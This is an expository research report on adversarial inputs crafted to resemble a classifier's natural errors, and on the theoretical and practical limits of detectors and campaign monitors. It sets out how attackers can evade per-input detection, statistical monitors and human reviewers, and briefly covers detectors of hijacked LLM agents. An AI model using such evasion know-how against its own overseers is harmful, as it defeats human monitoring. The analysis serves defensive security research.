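# Adversarial inputs that resemble a model's natural errors, and whether detectors can tell them apart

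## Model errors, adversarial inputs and detectors

An adversarial input is one that someone has chosen or altered to make a machine-learning model err. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004 and the first effective methods against neural networks to 2013, when two groups discovered them independently. One defence is a detector, a second program that examines each input, or the model's response to it, and flags suspicious inputs. Models also make mistakes when there is no attacker, and an attack that resembles one of these natural errors may be harder to flag than one with distinctive features. Whether detectors can tell attacks from natural errors depends partly on how researchers define "attack", "error" and "detection", and they use each word in more than one sense.

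### From input to label

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Given a picture of a handwritten digit, a neural network passes the pixel values through layers of arithmetic and ends with one number per class, called a logit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a model has only the classes "3", "8" and "5", and their logits are 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The label is the class with the highest probability, here "3". Adding the same amount to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits contain some information that the probabilities don't, and a detector can use either. The probabilities are only outputs of the model, and a network can assign 99% to a wrong class.

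A classifier with two classes needs only one score. A malware filter, for example, computes a score for each file and blocks the file if the score passes a threshold. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, built such a filter from 500 small decision trees whose outputs add up to the score. They trained it on 2.6 million files collected over a year and tested it on 606,000 files from the following twelve weeks, half of them malicious. At a threshold that blocked 1% of the benign files, the filter caught 94.48% of the malware. Although this is a good result, the filter still blocked about 3,000 harmless files and let through about 16,700 malicious ones.

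One ordinary cause of such errors is that a model learns whatever combination of features worked on its training sample, and later inputs can differ from that sample. Joyce and colleagues found that their filter coped with new versions of known malware families but did worse on 75 families absent from the training data, though part of the measured drop comes from how rare those files were in the test. Another cause is that some inputs are hard to label. The dataset counts a file as malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it and as benign if none does, and it leaves out the files in between. A filter in use has to classify the omitted files too, so its error rate is probably higher than the benchmark figure.

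Image classifiers have the same trouble with unusual scenes. Ian Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged the picture only as "material". Goodfellow (2018) used the photograph in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* to show that benchmark images are tidier than the pictures people take.

### False positives, false negatives and attacks that force them

For a malware filter, "positive" means malicious. A false positive is a benign file that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a malicious file that it lets through. When there are more than two classes, both terms are defined relative to a particular class. For example, an "8" that a classifier labels "3" is a false positive for "3" and a false negative for "8".

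A natural error is a misclassification that happens without an attacker, and a crafted error is one caused by an attacker. This distinction is hard to apply to malware, because every malicious file has a hostile author. The workable distinction is between a file that the filter misses because its kind is new and a file that its author shaped to get past the filter. Even these are hard to separate in real collections. Joyce and colleagues gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products detected at first. They call these files evasive, but their collection method cannot show which ones were designed to evade detection and which were merely unfamiliar.

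An attacker can try to cause either a false negative or a false positive. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) classifies attacks partly by which of these errors they cause, following an earlier scheme by Marco Barreno and others for spam and intrusion filters. In a false-negative attack, the model classifies a positive input as negative, such as when a filter accepts malware as harmless. Most attacks on image classifiers are of this kind, since a person still recognises the object and the network does not. In a false-positive attack, the model classifies a negative input as positive, such as when a filter flags harmless software as malware or a network confidently labels an image that is meaningless to a person. The paper also separates targeted attacks, which steer the model to one chosen class, from non-targeted attacks, which succeed if the model chooses any wrong class.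 The two are equivalent when there are only two classes.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, argued that research had neglected the false-positive side, and they gave it a stricter form. Let $f_1$ be the classifier under attack and $f_2$ the true class, as human judges would give it. The familiar attack turns an input $x$ into $x'$ so that the model's answer changes and the truth does not:

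$$f_1(x') \neq f_1(x), \qquad f_2(x') = f_2(x)$$

They call this Type II, after the statistical name for a false negative. A Type I attack reverses both conditions:

$$f_1(x') = f_1(x), \qquad f_2(x') \neq f_2(x)$$

Type I and Type II attacks can both start from an image of a "3" that the classifier labels correctly. A Type II attack changes the image slightly, so that it still shows a "3" but the classifier labels it "8". A Type I attack redraws the image as a real "8", but the classifier still labels it "3".

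The two attacks exploit different defects. Suppose the truth depends on features A and B, but the classifier has learned to use A and C, which worked just as well on the training data. A Type II attack changes C, the unnecessary feature, which changes the classifier's answer but not the truth. A Type I attack changes B, the missing feature, which changes the truth but not the answer. Tang and colleagues showed that a model can perform very well and still have this second defect. They trained a small network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, and it erred on fewer than one in 10,000 random test points. Because the network had 90 hidden units, there were ten directions in which moving a point had no effect on the output. An attacker could move any point on the inner sphere along these directions to the outer sphere and so create an error, even though such errors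 almost never occurred naturally.

In experiments on images, researchers used a generative model that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can reconstruct the image from that list. They adjusted the numbers until the image changed class but the classifier's label stayed the same. One "4" became a "5" that the classifier still labelled "4" with 99.41% confidence. On 1,000 face photographs, they tried to change the person's apparent gender while a face-recognition network still matched the new face to the original person. Thirty annotators judged 69.8% of these attempts successful.

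Later work calls the same idea an invariance-based adversarial example, because the model's output stays the same when it should change. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that protecting a model against one kind of adversarial example can make it more vulnerable to the other. They tested a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images when each pixel changed by up to 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). But changes of that size can turn one digit into another. On images that Tramèr's group altered by hand within the limit, the model agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that there was still no method that improved resistance to invariance-based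 examples while keeping resistance to the familiar kind.

### Narrow and broad definitions

In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a slightly changed copy of an input that the model gets right. Tramèr and colleagues write it as follows: start from an $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and find an $x^*$ with

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|x^* - x\| \leq \varepsilon$$

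where $\|x^* - x\|$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is a limit small enough, one hopes, to leave the true class alone. The attraction is practical. Nobody has to label the altered image, since it inherits the label of the original, and a computer can therefore test thousands of attacks without a human judge. The definition also keeps natural errors out by construction. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes one condition for just this purpose, to separate adversarial examples from points that the model misclassifies with no adversary at work.

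The broad sense does not require a small change to the input. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. Goodfellow, who co-wrote that definition, prefers it. He counts the apple in the mesh bag as an adversarial example because he went looking for a setting that would fool the model. He also counts failed attempts, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Usage is still not settled. NIST's glossary requires both that someone modified the input and that the model misbehaved, which would exclude the apple.

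The broad sense of "adversarial input" suits the problem of detection better, because a real attacker has no reason to limit pixel changes, and this report uses the term in that sense from here on. Whether an input is adversarial then depends partly on who supplied it, and the input itself need not show any trace of this. An attacker may simply submit an unmodified picture that the model is known to misread. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in mathematical form. If a Type I attack may change the image without limit, then any untouched digit that the classifier mistakes for an "8" counts as an attack on any real "8". They called this case trivial and added a size limit to exclude it. The case is hard for a detector, however, because the attack and the natural error are the same picture.

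### What a detector does

A detector is separate from the classifier and judges whether an input is benign or adversarial. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a system that gives no label when the detector flags an input; other systems might send the input to a person. Feature squeezing, a simple example of a detector, runs the classifier on the image and on a smoothed copy with fewer shades, then flags the image if the two outputs differ by more than a threshold. The idea is that simplifying the image removes a small adversarial change but leaves an unaltered "3" recognizable.

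A detector makes errors of its own. A false alarm is a flag on an input that it should pass, and a miss is a pass for an input that it should flag. Which inputs it should flag depends on its job. An attack detector tries to flag only what an attacker supplied. An error detector tries to flag any prediction that is likely to be wrong, whatever the cause. (A campaign monitor works on another level, looking at many inputs together for signs such as a rise in the error rate.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 files reach a malware filter with a detector attached:

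| File | Classifier's result | Files | Detector flags | Detector passes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | Correct | 8,910 | 90 | 8,820 |
| Benign | False positive (natural) | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Ordinary malware | Correct | 850 | 10 | 840 |
| Ordinary malware | False negative (natural) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Malware altered to evade | Correct (attack failed) | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Malware altered to evade | False negative (crafted) | 80 | 60 | 20 |

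The classifier makes 220 errors, of which 90 are false positives and 130 are false negatives. The detector raises 245 flags. As an attack detector, it misses 25 altered files and raises 170 false alarms on unaltered files. As an error detector, it misses 90 errors and raises 115 false alarms. The flags are the same in both cases, but the 70 on natural errors count as false alarms for attack detection and as correct detections for error detection.

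The table also shows that an average false alarm rate can mislead. When used to detect attacks, the detector raises false alarms on 1.7% of the 9,900 files that no attacker altered. But it flags 50% of the natural errors among those files, compared with 75% of the crafted errors. The average is low because the classifier got most of the unaltered files right, and those are easier to tell apart from crafted errors.

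Most detectors give each input a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an input is flagged. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of inputs the detector correctly flags, out of those it should flag, against the share it wrongly flags, out of those it should pass. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random input that should be flagged scores higher than a random input that should pass. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

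Tang and colleagues give three points on such a curve. They ran feature squeezing on 500 digit images and on attacked versions of them. At thresholds where it flagged 5.0%, 10.2% and 23.4% of the clean images, it caught 87.2%, 97.4% and 99.8% of the images from DeepFool, a standard small-change attack, but only 7.6%, 12.2% and 30.6% of the Type I images. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of roughly 0.97 for DeepFool and 0.54 for Type I, where 0.5 is chance. The difference at the last threshold, 30.6% against 23.4%, is probably not due to chance, so the detector probably had a slight ability to pick out Type I images. Because the classifier labelled nearly all the clean images correctly, these results don't show how the detector would have scored digits that the classifier misread without an attack.

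AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Joyce and colleagues' malware filter classifies files with an AUROC above 0.99, but misses one malicious file in eighteen at a false-positive rate of 1%. Many malware tasks call for false-positive rates below 0.1%.

Any such figure also depends on what the attacker knew. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against attackers with different levels of knowledge. An oblivious attacker, which *RAID* (2020) calls a static adversary, attacks the classifier without knowing about the detector. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack against it. In the strongest case, this attacker knows all of the detector's parameters and searches for an input that both fools the classifier and evades the detector, two aims that *Two Souls in an Adversarial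 Image* (2021) treats as independent. An intermediate attacker knows the type of detector but not its parameters, and can practise on a substitute they build themselves.

Carlini and Wagner regard the oblivious attacker as the weakest test, one that any defence should pass easily. Goodfellow argues that the outcome depends on who moves first. The defender usually wins if it can train on the results of a method the attacker has already committed to, but defence becomes extremely difficult if the defender has to publish a detector that the attacker can study.

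## Why an attack might be made to look like an ordinary mistake

An attacker who knows about a detector will often try to make an adversarial input resemble one that the classifier labels correctly, as in the mimicry attack of *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019). Error camouflage is a different strategy: the attacker makes a crafted error resemble the mistakes that the model already makes on its own. The argument that this should work has four premises:

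1. The model makes natural errors.
2. The defender tolerates some of these errors, because investigating every one would cost too much.
3. The defender observes only certain features of an input and of the model's response to it.
4. The attacker can produce crafted errors whose observed features match those of natural errors.

If all four are true, a detector that flags many of the crafted errors will also flag a similar share of the natural ones, which is more flags than the defender will accept.

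According to *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019), researchers had treated models' natural errors as "a fact of life" and had mostly tried to reduce them by making classifiers more accurate. Models do make such errors, and any detector works from a limited set of measurements. The doubtful premise is that adversarial inputs can match natural errors on those measurements. The match is exact if the attacker draws unaltered inputs at random from those the model already misclassifies. For altered inputs, it depends on the attack and on what the detector measures, and only experiments can settle it.

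### Versions of the idea in different fields

No single paper seems to have founded this argument. Versions of it appear in separate lines of work, sometimes only in passing.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied software that records an application's calls to the operating system and raises an alarm at unusual sequences. Almost all such software ignored the calls' arguments, so opening a harmless library file looked the same as opening the password file. Most of the paper is about imitating normal behaviour, but one passage describes disguising an attack as an ordinary error. After an intruder has finished, the hijacked application may behave abnormally and reveal the intrusion. Wagner and Soto suggested that the intruder could instead make it crash as if from an ordinary bug. Administrators see occasional crashes and may ignore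 another one, although the plan carries some risk for the intruder. Years later, Goyal, Han and colleagues, in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do*, asked, for newer intrusion detectors, whether malicious acts differ innately from regular activity.

In electric power grids, tolerance of errors is an explicit number. A control centre estimates the state of the grid from many meter readings $z$, works out what the meters should have shown if the estimate $\hat{x}$ were right, and raises an alarm if the total discrepancy is too large:

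$$\|z - H\hat{x}\| > \tau$$

The matrix $H$ describes how the readings depend on the state. Even meters that nobody has tampered with are slightly inaccurate, so engineers choose the threshold $\tau$ so that ordinary noise exceeds it with a small, known probability. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, described attacks that leave the discrepancy unchanged, and a generalised version that can increase it as long as it stays below the threshold. In simulations, the generalised attack could distort the estimate even when the original one was impossible.

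A similar idea appeared in distributed machine learning, where a server combines results from many computers training one model together. Defences discard results that lie far from the rest. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, kept every malicious value within the normal spread of the honest ones, measured in standard deviations. With 20% of the computers corrupt, they cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%, and the existing defences did not detect the attack.

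These cases support the general idea, but the power-grid and distributed-learning attacks hide in noise that follows a known statistical law. A classifier's natural errors are more varied, and the defender can observe them in more ways.

### A limit on every detector

The argument can be stated as a test between two probability distributions. Let $N$ be the distribution of the observed features among natural errors, and $C$ the distribution among crafted errors. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they assign to any set $A$ of feature values:

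$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A |C(A) - N(A)|$$

A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they never overlap. When the features fall into a few categories, the distance is also half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector receives only the classifier's confidence in its label:

| Confidence | Natural errors | Crafted errors |
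|---|---:|---:|
| Below 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% to 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Above 90% | 20% | 30% |

The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, so TV is 0.1.

A detector flags some set of feature values. Its detection rate $D$ is the probability of that set under $C$, and its false-alarm rate $F$ is the probability under $N$, where false alarms are for now flags on natural errors. By the definition of TV, the two rates cannot differ by more than TV:

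$$D \leq F + \mathrm{TV}$$

If half of the errors are natural and half are crafted, the detector's accuracy is the average of $D$ and $1-F$, and therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + D - F}{2} \leq \frac{1 + \mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

With a TV of 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 55%, against 50% for guessing. In the example, a detector reaches this by flagging every error with confidence above 90%, which catches 30% of the crafted errors and 20% of the natural ones. A defender who accepts only 1% false alarms can catch at most 11% of the attacks. Reaching 11% requires a set of feature values that contains 11% of the crafted errors and only 1% of the natural ones, so the true figure is often lower. With the distributions in the table, the defender would have to flag one in twenty of the errors with confidence above 90%, chosen at random, and would catch 1.5% of the attacks.

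This is a standard result, and researchers have applied it to different problems. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) relates it to the ROC curve, where TV is the greatest height of the best possible curve above the diagonal for random guessing. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives the corresponding upper limit on AUROC, $\tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TV}^2$, and shows that some pairs of distributions reach it. When TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.595.

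The limit is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows the true TV. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that a working detector gives only a lower bound. If a detector flags 75% of crafted errors and 50% of natural errors, TV is at least 0.25. A detector that does no better than chance doesn't show that TV is small, since a better detector might succeed on the same features. An attack that defeats one detector may therefore still be distinguishable from a natural error.

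### More features, and more kinds of error

A defender can raise the limit by observing more features. A detector can ignore any feature it is given, so adding features never makes its best rule worse, and TV can only stay the same or rise. The increase can be large even if each feature is useless alone. Suppose that, among both natural and crafted errors, half occur in dark images and half in bright ones, and half have low confidence and half high. Neither feature alone separates the two groups. But if the natural errors have low confidence only in dark images, and the crafted ones only in bright images, the two features together separate them perfectly.

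Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, give some evidence of how much the choice of features matters, though their study had no attacker. They had AI agents write programs to play games and do other tasks, along with checks to report when a program was failing, and then changed the environment so that some programs failed. In the game Seaquest, the checks written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed 52% of the failures. Adding checks on related quantities from the same records cut this to 3.7%, while adding unrelated quantities reduced it only to 50%. Extra features help only if natural and crafted errors differ in them. An actual detector can also get worse with more features if it has too few examples to learn from, even though the theoretical limit on detection has not fallen.

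The comparison so far treats natural errors as one population, but a classifier may misread some images because of fog, others because of an unusual angle, and others because the label is debatable. Garland analyses a similar problem in detecting AI-written essays, where students write in many different ways, and the result can be applied to errors. Suppose 10% of natural errors are of a kind whose features are within a total variation distance of 0.05 from the attack's. A detector that catches 80% of the attacks must then flag at least 75% of those errors, and so at least 7.5% of all natural errors.

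An attacker therefore doesn't need to imitate the whole range of natural errors. If the attack exactly matches one kind of error that makes up a share $w$ of the total, then every flag rule that catches a share $D$ of the attacks also flags at least $wD$ of the natural errors. It follows that

$$D \leq \frac{F}{w}$$

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the defender can catch at most 10% of attacks that copy a kind of error making up a tenth of all errors, and at most 2% if that kind makes up half. In the first case, the total variation distance (TV) can be as high as 0.9, so a large TV does not guarantee useful detection at a low false-alarm rate.

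### When attacks are rare

Even a good detector has trouble if crafted errors are few. Suppose that a system produces 50,000 natural errors and 50 crafted errors, and that its detector has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector flags 45 crafted errors and 500 natural ones, so only about one flag in twelve points to an attack. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the errors are crafted, the share of flags that are correct is

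$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

To get as many true alarms as false ones here, the defender would have to lower the false-alarm rate to 0.09% without catching fewer attacks. Correctly classified inputs can also trigger false alarms. If the errors arose among a million inputs, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% on the roughly 950,000 correct classifications would add about 950 false alarms.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this calculation for a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 was intrusive. Even if a detector caught all of these and raised false alarms on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would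 be correct. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore such a system. He acknowledged that his probabilities were guesses, but the argument does not depend on their exact values. Biggio (2024), in *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, still judged even extremely low false-alarm rates unacceptable in many security applications when malicious events are very rare.

The same problem affects detectors for AI agents, which check the record of an agent's actions for signs that planted instructions have hijacked it. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that if 2% of sessions contained an attack, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one, so only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct. That share ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on what proportion of the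 harmless sessions resembled attacks. A classifier's natural errors probably affect an attack detector in the same way as these harmless look-alikes.

Rarity protects attackers even when they don't disguise their attacks. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, argued that mimicry of normal program behaviour was no more important than false alarms and the range of attacks a detector covers. In the example of 50 crafted errors, the detector raises 500 false alarms even when the attacks are undisguised, which is already a serious workload problem for the defender's staff. If camouflage brings TV down to 0.1, the detector catches at most 5 or 6 attacks instead of 45, and about 1% of its flags are correct instead of 8%.

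### A few extra errors a day

A campaign monitor can avoid some of these limits by counting errors instead of judging each one. Suppose a classifier handles 1,000 inputs a day and makes natural errors on 5% of them. The expected number of errors is 50 a day, and if errors are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 6.9$$

An attacker who causes five extra errors a day raises the daily total by 0.7 standard deviations. An alarm set at that level would also go off on nearly one in four days without an attack. Over a longer period, however, the expected excess grows faster than the standard deviation, and it passes 3 standard deviations after about 17 days. After 100 days, the attacker has caused 500 extra errors, while the standard deviation of the total has grown only to 69. That excess is about 7 standard deviations, which chance would almost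 never produce.

Small differences in other features also add up over many samples. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two distributions differ by a total variation (TV) distance of $\delta$, batches of $n$ independent samples differ by at least $1 - 2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. For a $\delta$ of 0.1, a batch of 1,000 crafted errors and a batch of 1,000 natural errors have a TV of at least 0.98, although no detector could tell single errors apart with more than 55% accuracy. In practice, the crafted errors would be mixed with many natural ones, so the defender would need more data. *Securing Distributed Gradient Descent in High Dimensional Statistical Learning* (2018) notes that statistical errors are hard to distinguish from adversarial ones in small samples.

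The calculation favours the defender in two ways. First, it assumes that someone finds out which of the classifier's answers were wrong. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024) observe in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* that reliable labels are typically unavailable for malware and network attacks. If the defender can check only one input in ten, the 100-day excess falls from 7 standard deviations to 2.3. Second, the calculation assumes that the natural error rate stays at exactly 5%. New products, weather or customers could easily raise it to 5.5%, producing the same excess with no attacker. A sensitive monitor then reports many harmless changes. Cao and colleagues found something similar with a general monitor that learned the normal ranges of recorded quantities. In three of their task domains, it missed at most 18% of failures but raised alarms for 52% to 69% of the changed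 cases in which the program still worked.

Monitors are stronger when they count errors separately for each kind of input. This matters for data poisoning, in which an attacker adds misleading examples to a model's training data. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) added 126 examples and produced a 74% error rate on one group of similar images, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. The images the model later misread were unaltered, so a detector that looks for tampered inputs would find nothing. Suppose such a group made up 1% of the 1,000 daily inputs and had a normal error rate of 5%. The attack would add about seven errors a day, which is only one standard deviation of the overall count but about ten standard deviations of the group's count. But the defender would need to have chosen the right group to count, and classifiers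 often perform worse on some groups even without an attack.

### Which defenders camouflage fools

Making an attack look like an ordinary mistake works best against an attack detector. Designers either train the detector to pass natural errors or set its threshold high enough to avoid too many false alarms, so an attack that matches natural errors is more likely to pass as well.

Making an attack look like a natural error helps less against an error detector, which is meant to catch natural and crafted errors alike. Suppose that the detector flags 60% of natural errors and 2% of correct classifications. It will also flag 60% of crafted errors that match the natural ones, but only 2% of those that match correct classifications. Resembling a natural error still helps an attacker whose input would otherwise be flagged more often, but resembling a correct classification helps much more. *Natural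 and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* proposes a detector of this kind.

Camouflage may still help an attacker against an error detector, for two reasons. First, the attacker can imitate the 40% of natural errors that the detector misses, such as those in which the classifier is confidently wrong. The checks in Cao and colleagues' experiments missed even more, between 52% and 89% of failures in four of five task domains, although no one was trying to evade them. Second, even when the detector flags an attack and prevents a wrong decision, the defender may take it for a routine mistake, correct the label and move on, leaving the attacker free to try again.

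A monitor that checks only the daily error total will miss five extra errors a day, however odd each one looks. A monitor that adds up the excess over months, or counts each kind of error separately, may detect the attack campaign even if every crafted error perfectly imitates a natural one. Disguising each input therefore does little to hide how many there are, and vice versa.

An attacker may also want to fool the people who review alarms. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) distinguishes imperceptible attacks, which nobody can tell from the original recording, from plausible ones, which trained listeners would attribute to a natural cause such as a noisy phone line. Every imperceptible attack is also plausible, but a plausible attack can be clearly audible, which gives the attacker more freedom as long as the disguise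 suits the setting. For example, a command hidden in a song may arouse suspicion in an application where nobody plays music.

Human inspectors also disagree about what looks normal. *Hide and Seek* (2022) reports three experiments in which people wrongly flagged 5.23%, 12.46% and 23.70% of benign images. The highest rate came from inspectors who had no benign images for comparison. They also caught more of the adversarial images than inspectors in the second experiment, who had a few reference examples. This suggests that an attack disguised as an ordinary mistake works best against reviewers who know what ordinary mistakes look like and have learned to let them pass.

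### Unseen false negatives and dismissed false positives

When an attacker gets a malicious file past a malware filter, it looks like any other accepted file. Staff get no alarm and may learn of the error only after the file does damage. An attack disguised as a natural false negative therefore has to get past automatic detectors first. The disguise matters to people later, if investigators ask whether the file's author designed it to evade the filter or whether the filter missed it because that kind of malware was new.

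A false positive is visible from the start, because the filter blocks a harmless program and someone complains or an analyst receives an alarm. The analyst correctly concludes that the program is harmless and treats the block as one of the filter's usual mistakes, but may not ask whether someone caused it. An attacker might cause false positives to disrupt a service, waste the staff's time, or persuade the defender to loosen the filter before a real attack.

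Analysts have good reason to expect false positives. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied analysts' views on how common they are. Axelsson mentions older security lore that the time to defeat a burglar alarm is during the day, when guards are used to false alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a real problem in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. They may have relied on familiarity, which an attacker could exploit by imitating a familiar alarm. The study did not test this, and 12 people are too few to show how common the habit is.

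### What camouflage costs the attacker

To match natural errors, an attacker must give up some control over the result, most obviously the choice of target. If a digit classifier often confuses "3" with "8" but almost never with "1", an attacker who needs a "1" has no common error to copy. Rare errors are worse for hiding an attack, since the limit $F/w$ rises as $w$ falls. Extra cases of a rare error are also easier to detect by counting. If an error normally occurs twice a day, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, five extra cases put the first day's count 3.5 standard deviations above average. Wagner and Soto described a similar constraint on a patient intruder who waits until the detector would accept the malicious actions as normal. The intruder "has to get lucky", because that moment may never come.

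Imitating natural errors also limits how confident the attacker can make the model in its wrong answers. In the earlier example, only 20% of natural errors have a confidence above 90%. An attacker who always aims for that level raises TV to 0.8, and the defender can catch every attack by flagging 20% of the natural errors. To match the natural errors exactly, the attacker would have to accept a confidence below 60% in half of the attacks, and those attacks would fail against any system that acts only on confident predictions. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, describes a related tradeoff in which larger changes to an input cause more misclassifications but are easier to detect. The share of inputs that are both misclassified and undetected can therefore peak at a moderate strength. In one test on small photographs, the peak was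 about 13%.

The attacker also has to limit the number of attacks. In the campaign example, an attacker could cause 138 extra errors in 100 days, or 1.4 a day, and stay within 2 standard deviations of the expected total. Over a year the limit would be about 263, or 0.7 a day. The limit grows with the square root of time, so the daily rate keeps falling. This matters little to someone who needs to get only one malicious file through, but it would be too restrictive for a spammer who depends on volume.

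To imitate natural errors, an attacker must know what they look like to the defender. In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the attacker could estimate the normal spread of values from the computers it controlled. In the power-grid attack, the attacker needs access to protected meters and the current layout of the grid, which is normally available only in control centres. Liu and colleagues add that experienced operators may still notice something wrong. An attacker who can run a copy of the classifier can collect its natural errors, but has to guess which inputs the defender usually receives and which features the detector measures.

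## A model that treats attacks and ordinary errors as one class

Error camouflage assumes two groups of errors, natural and crafted, that an attacker tries to make alike. *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, by Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues at Symantec (2019), proposes that defenders treat them as one group from the start. The paper studies classifiers with two classes, such as malware filters. It calls every false positive and false negative "turbid" and every correct classification "clear", regardless of who supplied the input. Whether an input is turbid depends on the classifier and its threshold, so a file that one filter misclassifies may be clear for another.

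### Can a detector measure intent?

Echauz and colleagues doubt that detectors can tell attacks from ordinary errors. They argue that you can no more infer an attacker's purpose from the numbers in an input than you can infer whether the person who made it was left-handed. They saw a hint of the same view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, which concluded that the properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

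Many detectors had nevertheless scored well in tests, and Echauz and colleagues blame the design of those tests. Researchers typically make an adversarial copy of each image in an ordinary set, then measure how well a detector separates the copies from the originals. The model misclassifies every successful copy but classifies almost every original correctly. A detector that responds only to errors will therefore look like a good attack detector, even if it flags natural errors just as often.

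Two of the same researchers had built an earlier detector, described in *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018). It computed how training on an input would change a network's parameters, and compared the direction of that change with the directions for real training examples. The researchers reported AUROCs of 0.95 to 1, but their network had labelled all the unaltered digits correctly, so the digit test contained no natural errors that the detector could have confused with attacks.

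Their results on Android apps suggest the opposite. The network misclassified 9% of the unaltered apps, yet the detector reached an AUROC of 1. If the detector's test included those misclassified apps, a detector that couldn't tell them from attacks could have reached at most about 0.955, by perfectly separating the other 91% of unaltered apps from attacks and guessing on the rest. The detector may have picked up traces of the alteration, at least when the attacker was oblivious to the detector.

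Such traces can be quite specific. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained a network to identify an attack's algorithm and size limit from 17 possibilities. Given the exact change that the attack had made to an image, the network was right 99.4% of the time. A defender normally doesn't have the original image, so Nicholson and Emanuele also estimated the change by compressing the attacked image and subtracting the result. Accuracy was still about 85%. The attackers in this study didn't try to hide their method, but the result still weakens the comparison with left-handedness, because a detector may be able to recognise attackers' tools even if it can't measure intent. The comparison still holds for unaltered inputs, because no tool has left traces in them.

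### A classifier with one score

To work out the consequences, Echauz and colleagues built a mathematical model in which each input has a single score $s$, spread evenly between −10 and 10. The true label is malicious if $s + \xi$ is positive and benign otherwise, where $\xi$ is random noise from the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. An input with score $s$ is therefore malicious with probability

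$$P(\text{malicious} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The best possible classifier labels positive scores malicious and negative scores benign. Its chance of being wrong depends on how far the score is from zero:

$$P(\text{error} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{|s|}}$$

This is 50% at a score of 0, 12% at a score of 2 or −2, and 0.7% at 5 or −5. Averaging over all scores gives the natural error rate:

$$\frac{1}{10}\int_0^{10} \frac{ds}{1+e^{s}} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{10} = 0.0693$$

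Out of 10,000 inputs, 693 are turbid and 9,307 are clear. The turbid inputs cluster around the threshold, at an average distance of 1.2, compared with 5.3 for the clear ones. Some turbid inputs still have extreme scores, so even this simple classifier sometimes makes high-confidence errors without an attacker.

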